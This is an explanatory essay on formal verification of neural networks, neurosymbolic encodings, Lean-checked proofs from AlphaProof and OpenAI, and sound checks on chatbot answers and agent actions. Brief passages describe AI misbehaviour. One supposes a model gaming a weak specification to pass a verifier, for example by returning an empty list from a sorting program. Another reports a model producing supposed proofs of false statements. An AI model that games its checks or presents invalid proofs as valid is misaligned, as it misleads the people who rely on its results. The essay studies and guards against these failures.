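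Verifiers, like the tools for verified software, can also have ordinary bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect. These were not necessarily false proofs, since the count includes attempted disproofs without a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, 77 more than the winner, but this result is hard to judge. The proposers had mostly removed claims with known counterexamples, and no tool found a new one, so a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score.

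The competition therefore includes some questions with known answers, such as logic puzzles converted into networks, and others with hidden counterexamples. Verifiers could also output proofs for a separate program to check, as other solvers do. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring this as a longer-term goal. The requirement would matter for tools like Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but this doesn't prove that its code is sound.

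### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a practical method in 2019, works for much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If one answer has a probability of at least p under this noise, with p above one half, the majority answer provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

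σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer "pedestrian". A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives p ≥ 0.971 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is about 0.5 × 1.90 = 0.95. In an image of 10,000 pixels, every pixel can change by almost 0.0095 within this radius, slightly less than the 0.01 in the earlier example of an attack.

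A theorem derives the radius from p, and it covers every change within that radius, including the worst. But p is estimated from a sample, which will be misleading in up to one case in a thousand. The guarantee also applies to the exact majority answer, not the original network's answer. Heavy noise also makes images harder to classify. Some tools in the competition use a different statistical method, conformal prediction, to estimate the range of a network's outputs from random inputs. Its guarantee applies to further random inputs, so it allows rare exceptions that an attacker might find.

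### No formula for a pedestrian

A common objection to these proofs is that the most important claims have no formal specification. No one can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, so an engineer cannot prove that a car's network outputs "pedestrian" whenever the image shows one. Engineers train networks for this task largely because they lack such a description.

Local robustness can be specified without defining the object to be recognised, such as a pedestrian. It requires the network to give the same answer for all images close to one that people have labelled. If the label is wrong, the network may provably give the same wrong answer for all of them. The proof also doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different pose. The regions it does cover can be tiny; in one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

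A more ambitious reply uses a second network to describe the images. In another benchmark, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The claim to prove is that the estimate stays close to the original distance for every input in a certain range. This specification is about distance instead of individual pixels, but it covers only pictures the generator can produce. The two networks were also trained together, so they might make the same error about how a vehicle looks at 20 metres.

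Text has a similar problem. For the sentence classifiers in the table, a language model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers collected rewordings of a sentence, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all of their lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording they didn't collect may lie outside it. A counterexample may also be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

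One can also specify the behaviour of the whole car, such as never coming too close to an object. This is easier to state, but proving it requires a model of the road and the camera, and mistakes in that model could hide failures. The objection is therefore strong for perception and much weaker for tasks such as aircraft advice, where the inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. Even there, someone has to make sure that the sensors measure them correctly.

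### When a network encodes a knowledge base

Instead of proving something about a network's outputs, one can ask whether its internal states represent a whole set of sentences, or knowledge base. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, define when this is so. One of their examples, with new labels, fits Ann's case:

- A: Ann is allergic to penicillins.
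- B: Ann once reacted badly to amoxicillin.
- C: Ann may not have amoxicillin.

The knowledge base consists of the fact A and the rules "C if A" and "C if B". The network has a unit for each letter and a hidden unit h. Each unit outputs 1 if its sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The sum is always 1 for A and always −1 for B. For h it is A + B − 1, so h comes on if either A or B is on. For C it is h − 1, so C takes the value of h.

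Suppose the network starts with only B and C on. After one update, only A and h are on. After another, A, h and C are on, and nothing changes from then on. If "on" means true, this final state represents the interpretation in which A and C are true and B is false. The rules give the same result under the usual convention for logic programs, which treats a statement as false if no rule supports it. (In classical logic, B would remain open.)

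The general definition considers the states that a network settles into or keeps returning to. A mapping assigns to each of these states a set of interpretations, and a further rule combines the sets, usually by taking their union or their intersection. The network is a semantic encoding of the knowledge base if two conditions hold:

- The combined set isn't empty, and every interpretation in it makes the knowledge base true.
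- The knowledge base entails a sentence exactly when every interpretation in the set makes that sentence true.

The network may never settle into a single state. Suppose it has two units, A and B, and each unit's sum is 2 minus its own value minus 1.5 times the other's value. When both are off, both sums are 2, so both come on. Both sums are then −0.5, so both go off, and this repeats forever. If the network starts with only one unit on, it reaches the same cycle. The cycle's two states represent the two interpretations in which A and B have the same truth value, so the network encodes the sentence "A if and only if B".

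If any mapping is allowed, a network with a single stable state encodes every consistent knowledge base, because one can declare that the state stands for the right interpretations. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system carries out every computation if states are matched loosely enough. They therefore study restricted mappings, such as one unit per basic sentence, or a pattern of activity across several units. But the definition contains no such restriction, so a claim that a network encodes some knowledge means little until one knows the mapping.

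### What the encoding theorems establish

One theorem gives conditions under which a network encodes a logic program. Each interpretation that makes the program true must have a network state that represents it. Both the network and repeated application of the program's rules must always settle, and each network update must match one round of applying the rules. The network's steps then correspond to inferences, which is not true of most networks. The theorem covers several existing methods for translating rules into weights.

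Another result concerns Hopfield networks, in which connections work equally in both directions, and penalty logic, in which each sentence has a cost for violating it. The best interpretations are those with the lowest total cost. Clara's network from the discussion of soft constraints can be written this way:

| Sentence | Cost of violating it |
|---|---|
| The record is accurate if and only if Clara is allergic | 4 |
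| Clara is allergic if and only if she reacted | 2 |
| The record is accurate if and only if she did not react | 3 |

If the record is accurate, the interpretation with the lowest penalty, 2, is that Clara is allergic and did not react. This is also the state with the highest harmony. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that a Hopfield network encodes a knowledge base in penalty logic if the network always reaches the state with the highest harmony. Many networks do not, including the earlier one with harmony 3bc + b + c. Adding randomness can in theory guarantee that a network reaches this state, but getting there usually takes far too long.

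These theorems show that a network and a set of sentences agree under a stated mapping, not that the sentences are true.

### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

The theorems mostly concern networks whose weights somebody has chosen to fit the rules. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn that this knowledge may disappear as further training changes the weights, and that there is no mathematical guarantee against it. A hospital that wrote its allergy rule into a network and then trained the network on old prescriptions would have to verify again that the network follows the rule.

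A different approach adds a penalty during training whenever the network's output breaks a rule. This encourages the network to follow the rule, but often not exactly, especially when the training examples conflict with it. A network can also satisfy a rule perfectly while misreading its inputs. Suppose a network recognises two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule then reports whether they are equal. If the network takes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0, the report is always correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It would cause errors if someone used the recognised digits for another purpose, such as adding them.

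The design of some networks guarantees that they satisfy a rule exactly, even after training. A classifier that always selects the label with the highest score, for example, gives exactly one label whatever its weights (ties aside). This guarantee is weak, since a network that diagnoses flu in every patient also has it. There are also proofs that whole classes of networks, including a form of transformer, correspond to particular logics. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, such a proof doesn't necessarily show how to translate a given network into sentences. The sentences might also be ones that nobody wanted the network to encode.

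Ordinary training fits the definition in a limited way. We can treat each labelled example as a sentence, such as "image 17 shows a pedestrian", and the training set as a knowledge base. Accuracy then measures how close the network comes to making all the sentences true. But a network with perfect accuracy on these examples encodes only their labels, which don't imply anything about an image outside the training set.

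Another option is to keep the logic outside the network. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) defines inference in combined systems as adding up, over all interpretations, the product of a logical value and a degree of belief, which usually comes from a network. One of its examples is the sentence "someone is happy only if they have coffee or a publication". Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to happiness, 0.5 to coffee and 0.2 to a publication, based on a camera image. If the three conditions are independent, the sentence is false with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so it is true with probability 0.64. Training cannot erase the sentence or change how the system evaluates it, but the accuracy of the 0.64 depends on the network's three probabilities and the independence assumption.

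## Learned systems checked by formal proof

A network can also propose proofs for a separate program to check. In 1988, Smolensky imagined a version of this in which an "intuitive processor" generates the goals and steps of a mathematical proof and a "rule interpreter" verifies that they are valid. The intuitive processor would suggest promising steps, whereas a purely symbolic program has to search through the possible steps one after another.

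Smolensky wanted the interpreter to be part of the network too. It would store rules as patterns of activity, retrieve the one that best matched the situation, and carry it out. He expected this to make communication between the interpreter and the rest of the network easy. He acknowledged, however, that such an interpreter would follow its rules only approximately and that nobody could build one yet. An approximate checker might sometimes approve an invalid step, so today's systems use a network to propose proofs and a conventional proof-checking program to verify them.

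### A proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. With suitable declarations for the names and predicates, Ann's argument looks like this:

```
theorem ann_amoxicillin
  (h1 : Allergic ann penicillins)
  (h2 : Member amoxicillin penicillins)
  (h3 : ∀ x c d, Allergic x c → Member d c → ¬ MayHave x d) :
  ¬ MayHave ann amoxicillin :=
  h3 ann penicillins amoxicillin h1 h2
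```

The labels h1, h2 and h3 mark the premises, and the arrow means "if … then". The line before ":=" is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. The proof applies the general rule, h3, to Ann, penicillins and amoxicillin, then supplies the two facts the rule requires. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that each item is what the rule requires in that position. The first fact must be that Ann is allergic to penicillins, which h1 states. If a language model wrote "h2 h1" instead, the kernel would reject the proof because h2 states a fact about a drug in the place where the rule requires Ann's allergy.

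Longer proofs are hard to write this way, so people usually build them with tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by a step. After every tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished proof. Authors can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and a proof that contains this placeholder is incomplete.

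### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to write Lean proofs largely by trial and error. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which has 3 billion parameters and takes the proof state displayed by Lean as input. The network outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need.

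During training, the system receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a goal splits into two parts that take 3 and 5 tactics, only the longer part counts, so the score from that point is −5 instead of −8. This encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

The network guides a search through a tree of possible proofs. At an ordinary branching point, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

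Q + c × π × √N/(n + 1).

Q equals γ^(T − 1), where γ is a discount factor and T is the estimated number of tactics left in the proof, so Q is higher when the proof seems closer to completion. π is the network's probability for the tactic, after an adjustment, and c controls how much the search explores. The search has tried this tactic n times, and all tactics at this point N times in total.

Suppose γ is 0.9, c is 1, and the network gives tactics A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The proof seems to need 5 tactics through A and 10 through B, so Q is 0.66 for A and 0.39 for B. If the search has tried A 15 times and B once, A's total is 0.66 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.78, and B's is 0.39 + 0.5 × 4/2 = 1.39. The search therefore tries B next, although A has the higher Q. Each attempt at B shrinks its bonus, the second term in the sum, so the search returns to A if B's Q stays low.

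AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. The main phase needed far more problems than existed in Lean, so a language model based on Google's Gemini translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned only from attempts that Lean had verified. A bad translation could still be useful because it was a definite statement to work on.

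AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for around 220 years. Translating the problems took roughly another 100,000 TPU days. For each of the hardest problems, a language model also writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general ones, and AlphaProof trains on them while it continues to attempt the original.

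Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on school competition problems (miniF2F), past International Mathematical Olympiad problems without geometry, and problems from the Putnam competition:

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with practice on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
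| 500 TPU days, with practice on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computation per problem rises by a factor of 360,000 and the share of Putnam problems solved doubles. The share solved also varies by subject. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

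At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, taking two to three days for each. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate system for the geometry problem together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

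### Finding proofs and accepting them

AlphaProof's percentages are performance scores that measure how often it finds a proof. Whether an accepted proof can be wrong depends on Lean. During the search, AlphaProof's software uses steps that would be unsound in a finished proof. When a goal splits into parts, for example, it temporarily closes all but one with a private axiom so that the search can work on the remaining part separately. The standard version of Lean therefore rechecks every finished proof, and a further command confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three built-in ones.

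Lean's final check gives the same guarantee whatever the network's weights are. If training had gone badly, AlphaProof would have found fewer proofs, but Lean would still have rejected invalid ones. The guarantee assumes that Lean's axioms are consistent and that its kernel has no bug of the kind found in other proof checkers.

A learned judge can accept an invalid proof, and this becomes more likely as a model makes more attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of invalid proofs, and a model makes 500 independent attempts to prove a false statement. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With a sound checker, the chance is zero after any number of attempts. GPT-5.4 produced supposed proofs for 62% of the false statements in BrokenArXiv. A sound checker would have rejected any formal version of those proofs, provided that the formal statements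 were also false.

### From contests to research

Formal proofs matter more in research because there is no answer key and few people can judge the work. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, another ten problems, produced by an internal version of Astra, then unreleased. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs for all ten, none containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Willison (2026) reports that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but notes that it did not disclose how many others it had spent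 as much on without success. The Lean proofs are good evidence for the ten theorems, but estimating how often Astra succeeds would also require the number of failures.

Scientific American reports that, according to experts who studied the manuscript, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially claimed that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Lean can't detect missing citations because it only checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms.

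### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Before Lean can check a mathematical claim, somebody has to translate the claim from ordinary language. A program that does this is performing autoformalisation. Take the claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or in other words that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. In Lean, this can be written as

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
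```

where ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …), ∃ for "there is" and ∧ for "and". A careless translator might write

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The statement "for every natural number n, there is a number p such that if p is larger than n, then p is prime" is well formed in Lean and true, but it has almost nothing to do with primes. Choosing p = 0 always works, because 0 is never larger than n, and an "if … then" sentence with a false condition is true. A model could prove the statement in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

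Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that is true in a textbook may be false when copied into Lean. A translation can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

Hubert and colleagues measured how often AlphaProof's translation model avoided such mistakes. A panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation for each of 50 olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems, and considered 60% of the olympiad translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct. Among the olympiad problems, 81.3% of the algebra translations were correct but only 33.3% of the combinatorics ones. The procedure included a syntax check, so most of the failures were presumably well-formed statements with the wrong meaning. These figures date from before the 2024 olympiad, and newer models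 may do much better. With 50 problems in each set, Hoeffding's margin for each overall rate is also 19 percentage points.

It is hard to design an automatic test for faithful translation. To select examples for training the translator, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that each new translation was equivalent to one an expert had written. But any two true statements are logically equivalent in the sense that both are true, so a powerful prover could pass the faulty statement about primes by proving it and the correct one separately. AlphaProof had little computing time for this test, which probably made such proofs difficult. The test also requires an expert's translation for comparison.

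Unfaithful translations can also be more common among the proved statements than among all the translations. Suppose 60 of 100 translations are faithful, and a prover finds proofs for 20 of these. If 20 of the 40 unfaithful statements are trivial, like the one about primes, the prover will prove those too. Half of its 40 proofs will be of the wrong statement, even though Lean correctly accepted all of them.

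For a single important theorem, experts can read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. But the written paper needs a separate check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and formalisation and verification took another 17.

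Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem may well be established, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

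### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some of the claims concern famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

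About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematics papers OpenAI published have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For these results, reviewers can concentrate on whether the formal statement expresses the claim, and then whether the paper presents the same proof. For the rest, they must check every step of the argument. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could be faulty.

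Errors turned up quickly. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty argument, so presumably nobody had formalised it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint, to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Only some of these are faults that a proof checker could find. (Accounts differ on who noticed the errors. Infobae credits outside experts, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found them in an internal audit.)

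The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this does not estimate the error rate, because it counts only mistakes found at once. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the majority that Lean has not checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of problems posed gives only a rough idea of the success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI selected the results it considered significant.

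A Lean proof does not make a paper readable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University reports that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A theorem that nobody understands can still be certain, but other mathematicians will find it hard to build on the methods behind it.

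In late October, OpenAI claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, for a basic type of logic puzzle, the worst-case time any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published both the text and a Lean version, and that three specialists are coordinating the review, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. By contrast, OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Outsiders cannot check the proof until it is released.

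### Soundness above 99%

Companies also want to check ordinary text this way, for example to make sure a chatbot's answers agree with their rules. Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services described a system for this in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). A language model first translates a written policy into logic, and people can inspect and correct the translation. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer too, and a solver determines whether it follows from the policy. If correctness is especially important, the system translates the answer several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent.

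Suppose a hospital's policy is that patients with a recorded penicillin allergy may not have amoxicillin unless a test has ruled the allergy out. A chatbot answers that Ann may have the drug because she has been tested. This doesn't follow from the policy, since the test may have confirmed the allergy. But if a language model translates the exception into formal logic as "unless the patient has had a test", the solver will correctly derive the chatbot's answer from the wrong rule. Translating the policy several times reveals the mistake if the versions differ, but not if the model mistranslates an ambiguous sentence the same way every time.

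Bayless and colleagues report that their system exceeds 99% "soundness" on their benchmarks. They explain this as a near-zero rate of false positives, which are answers the system approves as logically valid when they aren't. The figure measures the performance of the whole system, including the translation.

In logic, a single counterexample makes a proof system unsound. A score above 99% leaves room for counterexamples, and it can fall when the questions or policies change. The solver inside Amazon's system may be sound in this sense, but the system as a whole only has a low error rate.

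A user also can't work out from the rate alone how often an approval is wrong, because that depends on the mix of valid and invalid answers. Suppose the system approves 1% of invalid answers and 30% of valid ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are invalid, it would approve 1 invalid answer and 270 valid ones. If 900 are invalid, it would approve 9 invalid answers and 30 valid ones, so almost a quarter of its approvals would be wrong.

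A check on an AI system's actions can be sound in the logician's sense, but only relative to a description of the possible situations. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines such a check for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The check approves only actions that are acceptable in every situation that fits what the agent has observed. Suppose a hospital's software shows the agent a patient's allergy record but not her test results. The record fits both a situation in which a test ruled out the allergy and one in which nobody tested her. A sound check must refuse amoxicillin in both, although the drug would be safe in the first. Alglave and Cousot prove that a check can make exactly the right decisions only if situations that look the same to the agent always call for the same decision.

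Somebody still has to supply the possible situations, the rules and the meaning of each message, and the framework does not verify these. Correct evidence can also go out of date. In the framework's main example, an agent checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The recorded result is still true of the old draft but does not justify submitting the new one.

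### Programs with proofs

A language model can also write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a verifier then accepts or rejects the proof. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language whose solver finds much of the proof automatically. The tasks differed between the languages, so the differences in these rates are not due to the languages alone.

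A program can pass the verifier and still be useless if the specification is too weak. Suppose the specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A model trained to get programs past the verifier may well find such a loophole, since returning an empty list is much easier than sorting. To close it, the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Developers can look for loopholes beforehand by checking whether obviously wrong programs pass, much as Fonseca and colleagues did when they damaged verified code.

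Mathematics and sorting suit formal checking because people can state exactly what they want. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count AlphaProof among the successes of combining networks with symbolic reasoning, and they think such combinations are probably necessary for reliable AI. But they warn that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify, and that combining the two approaches is not enough to make a system trustworthy. Their case for the combination is stronger when the goal is guarantees than when it is ability, since language models now write nearly perfect olympiad proofs in ordinary language.

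For many tasks, people can formally specify only part of what they want. A hospital could require proof that its prescribing software never recommends a drug from a class on the patient's allergy list. But it could not formally specify which of the remaining antibiotics is best, because that depends on facts about the infection and the patient that no one has fully formalised. The hospital would have to track patients' outcomes to find out how good those choices are.
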